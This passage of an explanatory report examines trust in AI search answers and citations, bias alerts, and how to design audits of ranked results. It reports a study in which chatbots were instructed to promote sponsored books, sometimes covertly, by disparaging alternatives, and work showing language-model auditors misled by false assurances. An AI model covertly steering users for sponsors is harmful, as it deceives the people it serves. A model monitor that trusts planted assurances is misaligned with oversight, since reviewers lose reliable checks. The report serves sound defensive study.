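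The other four groups saw the AI version with one feature added. An explanation of how AI Overviews work, adapted from Google's own, made no difference to average trust. Another feature showed the percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful. The software picked this number at random, from 65% to 95% or from 5% to 35%, regardless of the answer. People still trusted answers with low numbers less than those with high ones.

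Adding source links raised trust, and the increase was about the same when some of the links were bad. In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. They left the other two answers alone because Google's own links for them were already faulty. People in the experiment didn't react to one bad link among several, but it didn't test answers in which every source was false.

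In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Even random citations raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

The last feature was coloured highlighting, which marked statements green if Google Search had supposedly found similar content and orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Some people saw both colours and others saw only orange. Trust fell in both groups, but more among those who saw only orange.

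Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't fully support this, because no participant saw only green, the colour for high confidence, which might have raised trust. The researchers put orange, the colour for low confidence, on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence, so participants may have been right to trust those answers less. Participants rated the answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange statements or everything on the page.

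The highlighting didn't lead to more careful reading either. People who saw it spent less time on the answers than those who saw plain text, while people who saw source links spent more.

### Why an unchecked citation looks like competence

In human writing, a citation is some evidence of care. The writer had to find the source, and anyone who invents one risks embarrassment when a reader looks it up. Readers can therefore learn to trust work with citations without opening them. How much a citation should change their belief depends on how much more often good answers have one:

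odds that the answer is good, after seeing a citation = odds before × (share of good answers with citations / share of bad answers with citations)

Suppose 80% of articles on a subject are good, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 60% of the good articles have citations and only 20% of the bad ones do, a citation triples the odds to 12 to 1, and the reader can be 92% confident that an article with citations is good.

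AI search adds links automatically, so this reasoning no longer works. All 7,583 Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one page. If good and bad answers always have citations, the ratio is one and the reader should remain 80% confident. A reader who still treats citations as a sign of a good answer will be 92% confident without having checked anything.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which compared six AI models answering questions about the news, also suggests that frequent citations are a poor guide to quality. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Across all six, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a real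 relationship.

Opening the cited source won't always expose manipulation. When an AI service repeats a claim from a planted post, its citation is accurate because the page exists and contains the claim. The reader would need an independent source to discover that the claim is false.

### What the cited pages support, and who opens them

The audit by Xu and colleagues suggests what people would find if they did check. It found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of claims, but this is probably an overestimate. The software couldn't check social media or video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures also changed between when Google wrote an Overview and when the software fetched the source. The automated checker seems reliable, since it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

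An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many answers. Only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim. If the unsupported claims were spread evenly, a 13-claim Overview would have about a 22% chance of containing none. The unsupported claims therefore seem to cluster in some answers, although short Overviews and outdated weather figures explain part of the gap between 22% and 42%. Because of this clustering, a warning on the worst answers could cover many of the unsupported claims.

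*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found much weaker support for statements in 3,474 medical Overviews than Xu and colleagues, who found support for 94.8% of health claims. Only about half of the statements had citations that the researchers could check, and the cited text supported an estimated 56.7% of those, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Another 21% of all statements were factual claims without a citation.

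The two studies used different queries and checking software, but much of the gap between their results may come from how they matched claims to sources. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it, while the medical study checked each statement only against its own citations. A reader who follows the link beside a claim makes the same check as the medical study, and may find no evidence on that page even though another cited page has it.

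People rarely open the sources cited in AI Overviews. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People opened a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The 1% may be slightly too low because the researchers counted only the first three cited links, the only ones the desktop page initially showed.

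*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the most recent field data. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen gave 1,065 people a browser extension that left Google unchanged for some, removed AI Overviews for others and sent the rest to Google's AI Mode. On searches that would normally produce an Overview, people made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search with the Overview and 0.61 without it. In an article about the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the clicks on pages with an Overview, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 such searches.

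People may rarely check sources even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Students clicked on sources most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They hovered over sources more often than they opened them, so some may have only glanced at the title. Average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. The sample is too small to give precise rates.

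Some people don't click a citation because they already know enough to judge the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a ranking model that increased clicks but reduced the predicted number of people who left satisfied without clicking. A search company that judged its citations only by clicks could therefore favour a worse page.

Even so, readers check too rarely to catch most unsupported claims. If the rates from these studies applied to the same searches, up to about 580 of every 1,000 Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim, but readers would open a cited page in only 10 to 30 of them. The median Overview cites eight pages, so a reader who opens one usually checks only part of the answer.

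### Alerts about a biased ranking

People can learn about a problem from a warning without opening anything. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues reported testing such warnings on 3,600 people, mostly Americans, who researched David Cameron and Ed Miliband on a mock search engine. As in the warm-up experiment, the 30 results either listed one candidate's pages first or alternated between the two.

A third of the participants saw no alert. Another third saw a low-detail alert, a banner at the top of the page naming the candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw a high-detail alert, which added a mark beside each result to show which candidate that result favoured. When the results alternated, the banner said that the page did not appear to be biased.

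The table covers only people who saw a biased ranking. The preference gap is the difference in average preference, on an 11-point scale, between people who saw the pro-Cameron ranking and those who saw the pro-Miliband ranking.

| Alert | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Preference gap | People who mentioned bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 2.71 points | 8.1% |
| Low detail | 22.1% | 1.70 points | 21.5% |
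| High detail | 13.8% | 0.75 points | 23.4% |

The high-detail alert removed about two-thirds of the vote shift. Its effect on clicks may explain why it worked better than the low-detail alert, which was only a banner. People who saw the high-detail alert clicked much more often on the 16th result, where the list switched to the other candidate. The pattern of clicks with the low-detail alert did not differ significantly from the pattern with no alert.

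The banner alone may therefore have made people discount what they read, while the marks also helped them find pages supporting the other side. This fits the idea that a biased ranking persuades people partly by determining which pages they read.

Fewer than a quarter of the people warned about a biased ranking mentioned bias when the researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered them. The question didn't ask about bias directly, and many others must have seen the banner, so these figures are minimums for how many people noticed the bias. When there was no alert, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% among people who mentioned bias and 36.8% among the rest. With the low-detail alert, they rose by 16.7% among people who mentioned bias and 23.6% among the rest. Noticing a bias seems to protect people only if they also understand what to do about it.

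Only the alternating order prevented the manipulation effect. An alert leaves the biased order in place, so someone who opens the first six results still reads six pages favouring the same candidate. With alternating results, the first six include three pages favouring each candidate, even if the reader doesn't notice the bias or make any effort.

However, alternating between competing sides works only when the service can identify them and has a reason to treat them equally, as it may with two candidates for prime minister. A list that alternated between honest and fake reviews of boat alarms would give half its places to the fakes.

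The alerts also relied on human raters, who had already scored every page for bias, an advantage that real alerts would lack. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would score pages automatically, but such software would make mistakes, and the experiment included no false alarms. A false alarm could push people away from a fair result. More people switched their vote away from the favoured candidate with the high-detail alert than with no alert, which the researchers interpret as resistance to attempted persuasion.

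Warnings that don't say what is wrong have been less effective. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on health searches in which a general warning about misleading information had little effect unless it came with clear facts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that one of their banners, which did not identify the unreliable results, reduced trust in accurate ones.

### A chatbot with books to promote

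A label beside a search result marks something separate from the rest of the page, but a chatbot that promotes one product in a conversation also describes the alternatives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a label still helps when the same chatbot does both.

Researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a shopper unaffected by sponsorship would choose one about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

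The last column of the table gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

| Condition | What shoppers saw | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Sponsored books at the top of each page, without labels | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
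| Chat, persuasion | A chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | A chatbot instructed to promote the books without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. People choosing a novel have their own tastes, unlike the students who needed a fact and clicked the top result. When the chatbot argued for particular books, most shoppers chose one of them. Only 22.3% of these shoppers reported any bias, and the share fell to 14.6% when the chatbot hid its aim. Those who noticed the bias could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured.

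One reason so few people noticed may be that persuasion looks much like ordinary help. The 34 people interviewed for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) often missed manipulative tactics that resembled a chatbot's usual politeness, flattery or long answers.

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the result doesn't prove that disclosure is useless. The labelled and unlabelled conditions also came from separate studies run about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

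The chatbots' methods of persuasion help to explain why the label had so little effect. They praised the sponsored books and raised doubts about the others or gave them short, flat descriptions. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot had played down the alternatives. A label on the sponsored book doesn't correct what the chatbot told the shopper about the rest. Some chatbots also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

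Afterwards, shoppers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five conditions. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. It fell just as much among shoppers who had seen the labels, so they learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

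### Less trust or better judgement

A feature that lowers trust may help people reject bad results, or it may just make them reject more of everything. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs results that are known to be good or bad, and has to measure how often people accept each kind:

discrimination = share of good results accepted − share of bad results accepted

Suppose a service returns 90 good results and 10 bad ones. The invented figures below compare a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", with a mark that appears mainly on the bad results.

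| Feature | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted | Discrimination | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 83 |
| General warning | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 67 |
| Mark on suspect results | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 87 |

The general warning prevents two mistakes with bad results but makes people reject 18 more good ones. A trust questionnaire would not show this. People accept 69 of the 100 results with the general warning and 85 with the mark. The warning would therefore seem to make them more careful, although they are no better at telling good results from bad.

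None of the three main experiments measured discrimination in this way. Li and Aral asked about trust in whole answers and did not separate accurate statements from doubtful ones. The election experiment had no correct vote, although its high-detail alert came closest to helping people discriminate because it gave different information about each result. In the book experiment, the software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and a shopper who avoided every labelled book would have escaped the chatbot's influence but could not have expected to get a better book.

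The measure has to cover individual results as well as their source. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people judge how reliable their adviser was, but it also led more people with a good adviser to accept its final answer, which was wrong. The same measure also works for features that change how people decide, such as asking them to choose an answer before they see the machine's.

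A general warning can still be worthwhile if bad results do enough damage. In the example, accepting a bad result would have to do more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is plausible when someone is choosing a carbon monoxide alarm, but less so when they are choosing a novel.

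## How to design an interface for auditing ranked results

An audit interface is the set of screens and procedures a person uses to check whether a ranking should be trusted. Its design depends on who is checking.

A searcher choosing a boat alarm has one answer, perhaps two minutes, and no access to the data behind the page, so they mainly need a quick way to test one claim. A reviewer at an online shop can look up seller records, filter scores and listings that never reached the first page, but works through hundreds of listings a week and needs help to stay alert. An outside auditor, such as a researcher or regulator, can send a service thousands of queries but sees only what it returns, so they need a sample that supports a conclusion about the whole service.

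### Judging an item before seeing its rank

A high rank suggests that an item is good, so a reviewer who sees the rank first may look for reasons to agree with it. The interface can hide the rank until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Like a medical checklist, this is meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, which is why psychologists call it a cognitive forcing function.

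*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

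When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start agreed with it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing measures, these figures were 48% and 27%. People working without the AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three measures did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

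Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people did about five points worse with forcing when the AI was right, though a difference that small could be noise. If the loss is real, forcing suits only some queues. In a queue with one bad result in 100, forcing would bring a 19-point gain on the bad result and a five-point loss on each of the other 99, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad result did more than about 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

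Hiding the rank removes only the influence of position, so an auditor who believes one of CORE's invented customer reviews will still believe it. Hiding the rank also suits auditors better than searchers, who use a ranking because they don't want to judge every page themselves.

### Making a check cheaper than the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should therefore help only if checking it is much easier than doing the task alone.

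In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, the software also drew the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, where following a line was far easier than finding the way out, the drawn route reduced these errors. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not, because people still had to trace them through the maze.

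In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

An audit interface can show each claim beside a record that could disprove it. For a boat alarm, it could show the model number and safety standard from the listing next to the certifier's register. A user can compare the two in seconds, without needing a laboratory to test the alarm. However, the shop has to obtain the register and keep it current. Many claims, such as "best for small cabins", aren't covered by any register, so a manipulator can switch to those.

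The maze test was also unusually favourable because the drawn route always exposed the error. A citation to a planted post wouldn't reveal the manipulation, so the record has to come from someone the seller doesn't control.

### Sampling what the ranker left out

Lawyers have a similar problem when a company searches millions of its own documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. They can check the search with an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the documents it left behind, called the null set. Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found such a sample reasonable and proportionate. The defendants had objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it.

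A shop can sample two null sets. Listings that rank too low for anyone to see may include good products that manipulated ones displaced, and listings that passed the shop's manipulation filter may include attacks it missed. An outside auditor can't sample either set, but can take a list of certified alarms and check which ones the service never shows.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that an audit sample has to come from the items the filter left out. Two shops' filters could flag exactly the same listings, even if every unflagged listing is honest in one shop and manipulated in the other. An auditor who reads only flagged listings would see the same thing in both shops, so no calculation from those listings can put a limit on how much the filter missed.

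The size of the sample matters just as much. If a share p of items is manipulated, a random sample of n items includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

When the auditor finds none, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, a sample with no manipulated items would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Items checked | Chance of including one if 1 in 1,000 is manipulated | Upper limit on the rate after finding none |
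|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 26% | 1.0% |
| 2,399 | 91% | 0.12% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.10% |

A clean check of 50 results is therefore weak evidence. The figure of 2,399 comes from legal practice, where *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number. The paper explains that a sample of this many documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. The exact limit is much tighter when the sample contains no relevant documents.

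A filter can miss much of the manipulation even when few of the listings it passes are manipulated. Suppose it catches 100 manipulated listings among 10,000, and the auditor finds none in a sample of 300 from the other 9,900. The limit of 1% still allows about 98 missed listings, so the filter may have caught only half of the manipulation. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

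They add that if the people reading the sample know or can guess the earlier decisions, the possible error has no limit. The court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) shows how to prevent this. It required a mixed sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had accepted, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that software had excluded before anyone read them. An expert judged them all without knowing which group each came from. Even careful experts disagree, though. According to Grossman and Cormack, an expert who judged a whole collection would find only about 65% of the documents that a second expert considered relevant.

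If the shop changes its filter after an audit, it needs a new sample, because the items that guided the change no longer provide an independent test.

### Sampling for targeted attacks

Random sampling works well for finding faults that affect the whole service. If a software error damages one result in 50 on every kind of query, a random sample of 300 results will probably reveal it. But manipulators concentrate on profitable queries, and a random sample may include very few of those.

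Suppose a service answers a million searches a day and 1,000 of them have a manipulated top result. All 1,000 are among the day's 10,000 searches for contested purchases. A random check of 50 searches from the whole day has a 5% chance of including a manipulated one, but a random check of 50 from the contested group has a 99.5% chance because one in ten of those searches is manipulated.

The auditor can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group:

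overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of searches × bad rate in the group)

To divide the work between groups, the auditor can estimate how much harm each might contain:

possible harm = searches × plausible bad rate × loss from each bad result

This gives carbon monoxide alarms more checks than they would get based on their share of searches. The sample should also cover many queries. A single attack can affect several results for the same query, so ten results from one search provide less information than one result from each of ten searches.

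This method depends on the auditor guessing which queries attackers will target. If an attack affects one of 10,000 equally common queries, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it, and a fixed list of famous targets that omits the query will never catch it. Part of the sample should therefore stay fully random. The auditor should also keep the list private and change it, or sellers will learn which queries to avoid.

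### Test items in the queue

A limit of 1% holds only if the reviewer recognises every manipulated item in the sample. The software can test this by placing known bad items, called seeded test items, among the real ones and measuring how many the reviewer catches. Seeding also makes bad items less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

Airports already do this with X-ray machines that project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags, then show screeners whether they caught the threat. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of these images and test them before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a catch rate of 88% at one European airport.

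That rate may not apply to real threats. When 51 screeners there rated 600 of the test images, they judged 34% to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

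If the test items are realistic, their catch rate can correct the sampling limit:

corrected limit = limit after finding none / share of bad items that reviewers catch

A reviewer who catches 70% of manipulated listings and finds none in 300 has shown only that the manipulation rate is below about 1.4%. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to check about 427 listings.

A small number of test items gives only a rough catch rate. Someone who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but their true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Test items also take up working time, and the shop has to keep them out of its live results. The shop learns little from them about attacks that nobody thought to imitate. If it used only obvious sales pitches as test items, it would not learn whether its reviewers notice the subtle invented statistics that SCI-Defense mostly missed.

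### A second ranker and a record of sources

Comparing the results with those from a different kind of ranker can help reviewers find listings to check. If a language model ranks a listing first and BM25 ranks it 80th, the reviewer can investigate why. Zhong and colleagues' planted passages, which did not work on BM25, would have produced a similar gap. EMPRA's passages worked on several rerankers trained on the same data, so the second ranker should differ in training data as well as type.

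The second ranker should add items to the reviewer's queue even when the first ranker hasn't flagged them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that adding a detector this way can only reduce what the system misses, though it gives reviewers more items to check. Chaining methods makes the system miss more. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, three steps that keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents keep only 42% when combined.

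Suppose two detectors catch 70% and 80% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated. Reviewing everything that either detector flags covers 94% of attacks, while reviewing only what both flag covers 56%. Many disagreements between the neural ranker and BM25 will be harmless, because a good page that uses different words from the query also ranks low on BM25. A relevant, well-written page that contains an invented fact may rank high on both.

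A source history would show who published a page, what else the account has posted and when the text changed. It could expose a campaign like the one the Fudan team bought for $14, and it could count articles from one publisher as one source. These benefits are inferred from how the campaigns worked, and no experiment has yet tested whether such a display helps reviewers of rankings. A history would not reveal a false claim on an old, respected site, and it could make reviewers suspicious of honest newcomers. Collecting account histories also raises privacy problems.

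### When the checker is a language model

Human checks are slow, so a shop may want a language model to review the queue. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) show that such a model can make the same mistake as a complacent person. In their October study, language models judged whether functions in C and C++ programs had security flaws. Each model also received notes from a program that analyses code without running it. They falsified some of the notes and compared the models' verdicts with those given when the notes on the same operations were true. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

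False assurances, which were notes claiming that the code contained a safety check it lacked, significantly reduced the detection of real flaws on several models, by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing, never significantly reduced accuracy. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. An alarm seems to prompt the model to look for the check, while an assurance makes it less likely to look.

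When asked in a separate request to check each claim against the code, the DeepSeek model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao then ran this check before the audit and showed the model which claims the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, its accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of requests.

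Simpler remedies were less dependable. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on another, where the gain could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help. Displaying a source history may not help either if users don't have to answer a question about it.

These results concern code, and none of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they can't show how often the strongest models would accept a false assurance about a web page. They do suggest that an automated reviewer given the note "passed the spam filter" may look less closely at the listings the filter missed. It is safer to have the reviewer judge the listing first, then verify the filter's reasons one at a time.

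### Slow screens and old labels

People may abandon an interface that slows them down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to give the lowest ratings for liking and trust to the designs that best helped them resist the AI's errors. But the average difference in their wish to use the system was small and not statistically significant, at 3.62 out of 5 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 without. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

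A service can limit the annoyance of extra checks by adding them only where a mistake could have serious consequences. It might add a step to searches for medicines and safety equipment but not for football scores. Employers can give reviewers time to check listings and stop paying them by the number they clear.

Users can come to approve results by reflex even when an interface requires them to stop and check. Islam, Sami and colleagues surveyed 63 people for *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), all of whom had briefly used an AI literature-review tool that stops at set points for human approval. Twenty-seven rated its usability highly, but 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, so it can't show how many would actually approve a bad summary.

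The wording of the question may encourage reviewers to examine the evidence. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, distinguishes tasks that a person can complete by copying the AI's verdict from tasks that require them to examine the evidence. A reviewer can answer "Is this listing acceptable?" by copying the filter's verdict if it is on the screen, but has to open the register to answer "Which safety standard does the register give for this model?" Trattner supports the theory with simulations, so the benefit for reviewers is still a prediction.

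A "verified" label may lead readers to stop checking. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) provides some evidence against this. A London university course gave students AI-generated study materials that a named tutor had checked, labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use the materials, and they continued to question the content. The researchers worked from notes of what students said and had no record of their checking.

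Those materials came from a fixed set of course documents, while a web page can change an hour after someone approves it. If 2% of approved pages changed in an important way each month, about 21% of the labels would be out of date after a year. A label should therefore state what the reviewer checked and when, as in "certificate number matched the register on 3 December". The software can store a fingerprint of the approved text (a short code that changes when the text does) and remove the label when the page's current fingerprint no longer matches. This won't detect that an issuer has withdrawn a certificate if the listing stays the same, so labels also need an expiry date.

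### A worked queue for one reviewer

Suppose an online shop gives one reviewer 600 items a week. At three minutes each, that is 30 hours of work. The software draws the items from five places and shuffles them together.

| Source of items | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random results from all searches | 300 | To limit the rate of widespread faults |
| Random results from contested, high-stakes searches | 150 | To find targeted attacks |
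| Results on which two rankers disagree most | 60 | To find suspicious cases quickly |
| Listings ranked out of sight or demoted by the filter | 50 | To find good products that customers can't see |
| Seeded test items | 40 | To measure the reviewer's catch rate |

When a reviewer checks a listing for a boat alarm, the screen first shows the query and the listing on the left and the certifier's register on the right. Everything else stays hidden until the reviewer records a verdict. The next table gives the steps and the basis for each. The direct evidence for these steps comes from other tasks, and the steps have not been tested together.

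| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The screen hides the item's rank, the filter's verdict and the part of the queue it came from. | Direct evidence for delaying an AI's suggestion, from Buçinca and colleagues; established practice in legal review; inference for search ranks |
| 2. The reviewer answers a question that requires the register, such as which standard it gives for this model. | Direct evidence that easy checks reduce errors in hard tasks, from Vasconcelos and colleagues; the wording rests on theory |
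| 3. The reviewer records "sound", "misleading" or "cannot tell", with a reason. | Direct evidence for answering first, though it did no better than a delay |
| 4. The screen reveals both rankers' positions, the source history and the filter's reasons, each as a claim to confirm or reject. The reviewer may change the verdict, and the software keeps both versions. | Inference; the nearest test used language models auditing code |
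| 5. If the item was a test, the screen gives the result at once. | Established practice at airports; inference for listings |
| 6. A second reviewer judges a random tenth of the items without seeing the first verdict. | Inference from how often experts disagree in legal review |
| 7. The software dates each approval and cancels it when the listing changes. | Inference |

Suppose the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the 300 random results, catches 32 of the 40 test items and finds nine misleading listings among the 150 contested results. The random sample alone would put the overall rate of misleading results below 1%. Correcting for the 80% catch rate raises that upper limit to 1.2%. With only 40 test items, the true catch rate could be as low as 64%, which would raise the limit to about 1.5%.

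The contested searches look much worse. The reviewer found 6% of their results misleading, which rises to an estimated 7.5% after correcting for those the reviewer missed. If these searches make up 2% of the total, they add only 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate. A reviewer with this catch rate would find none of their misleading results in a random sample of 300 results about 70% of the time. The shop could truthfully report a clean random audit even though about one in 13 results for safety equipment was misleading.

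Both estimates exclude items from the disagreement list, because the software chose them for looking suspicious. Even if all 50 randomly sampled hidden listings were rightly hidden, up to 5.8% of all hidden listings could still be good products that customers never see.

The shop would remove the nine listings, look for others from the same sellers and adjust its filter. It would then draw a new random sample from the contested searches to check whether the change had worked.
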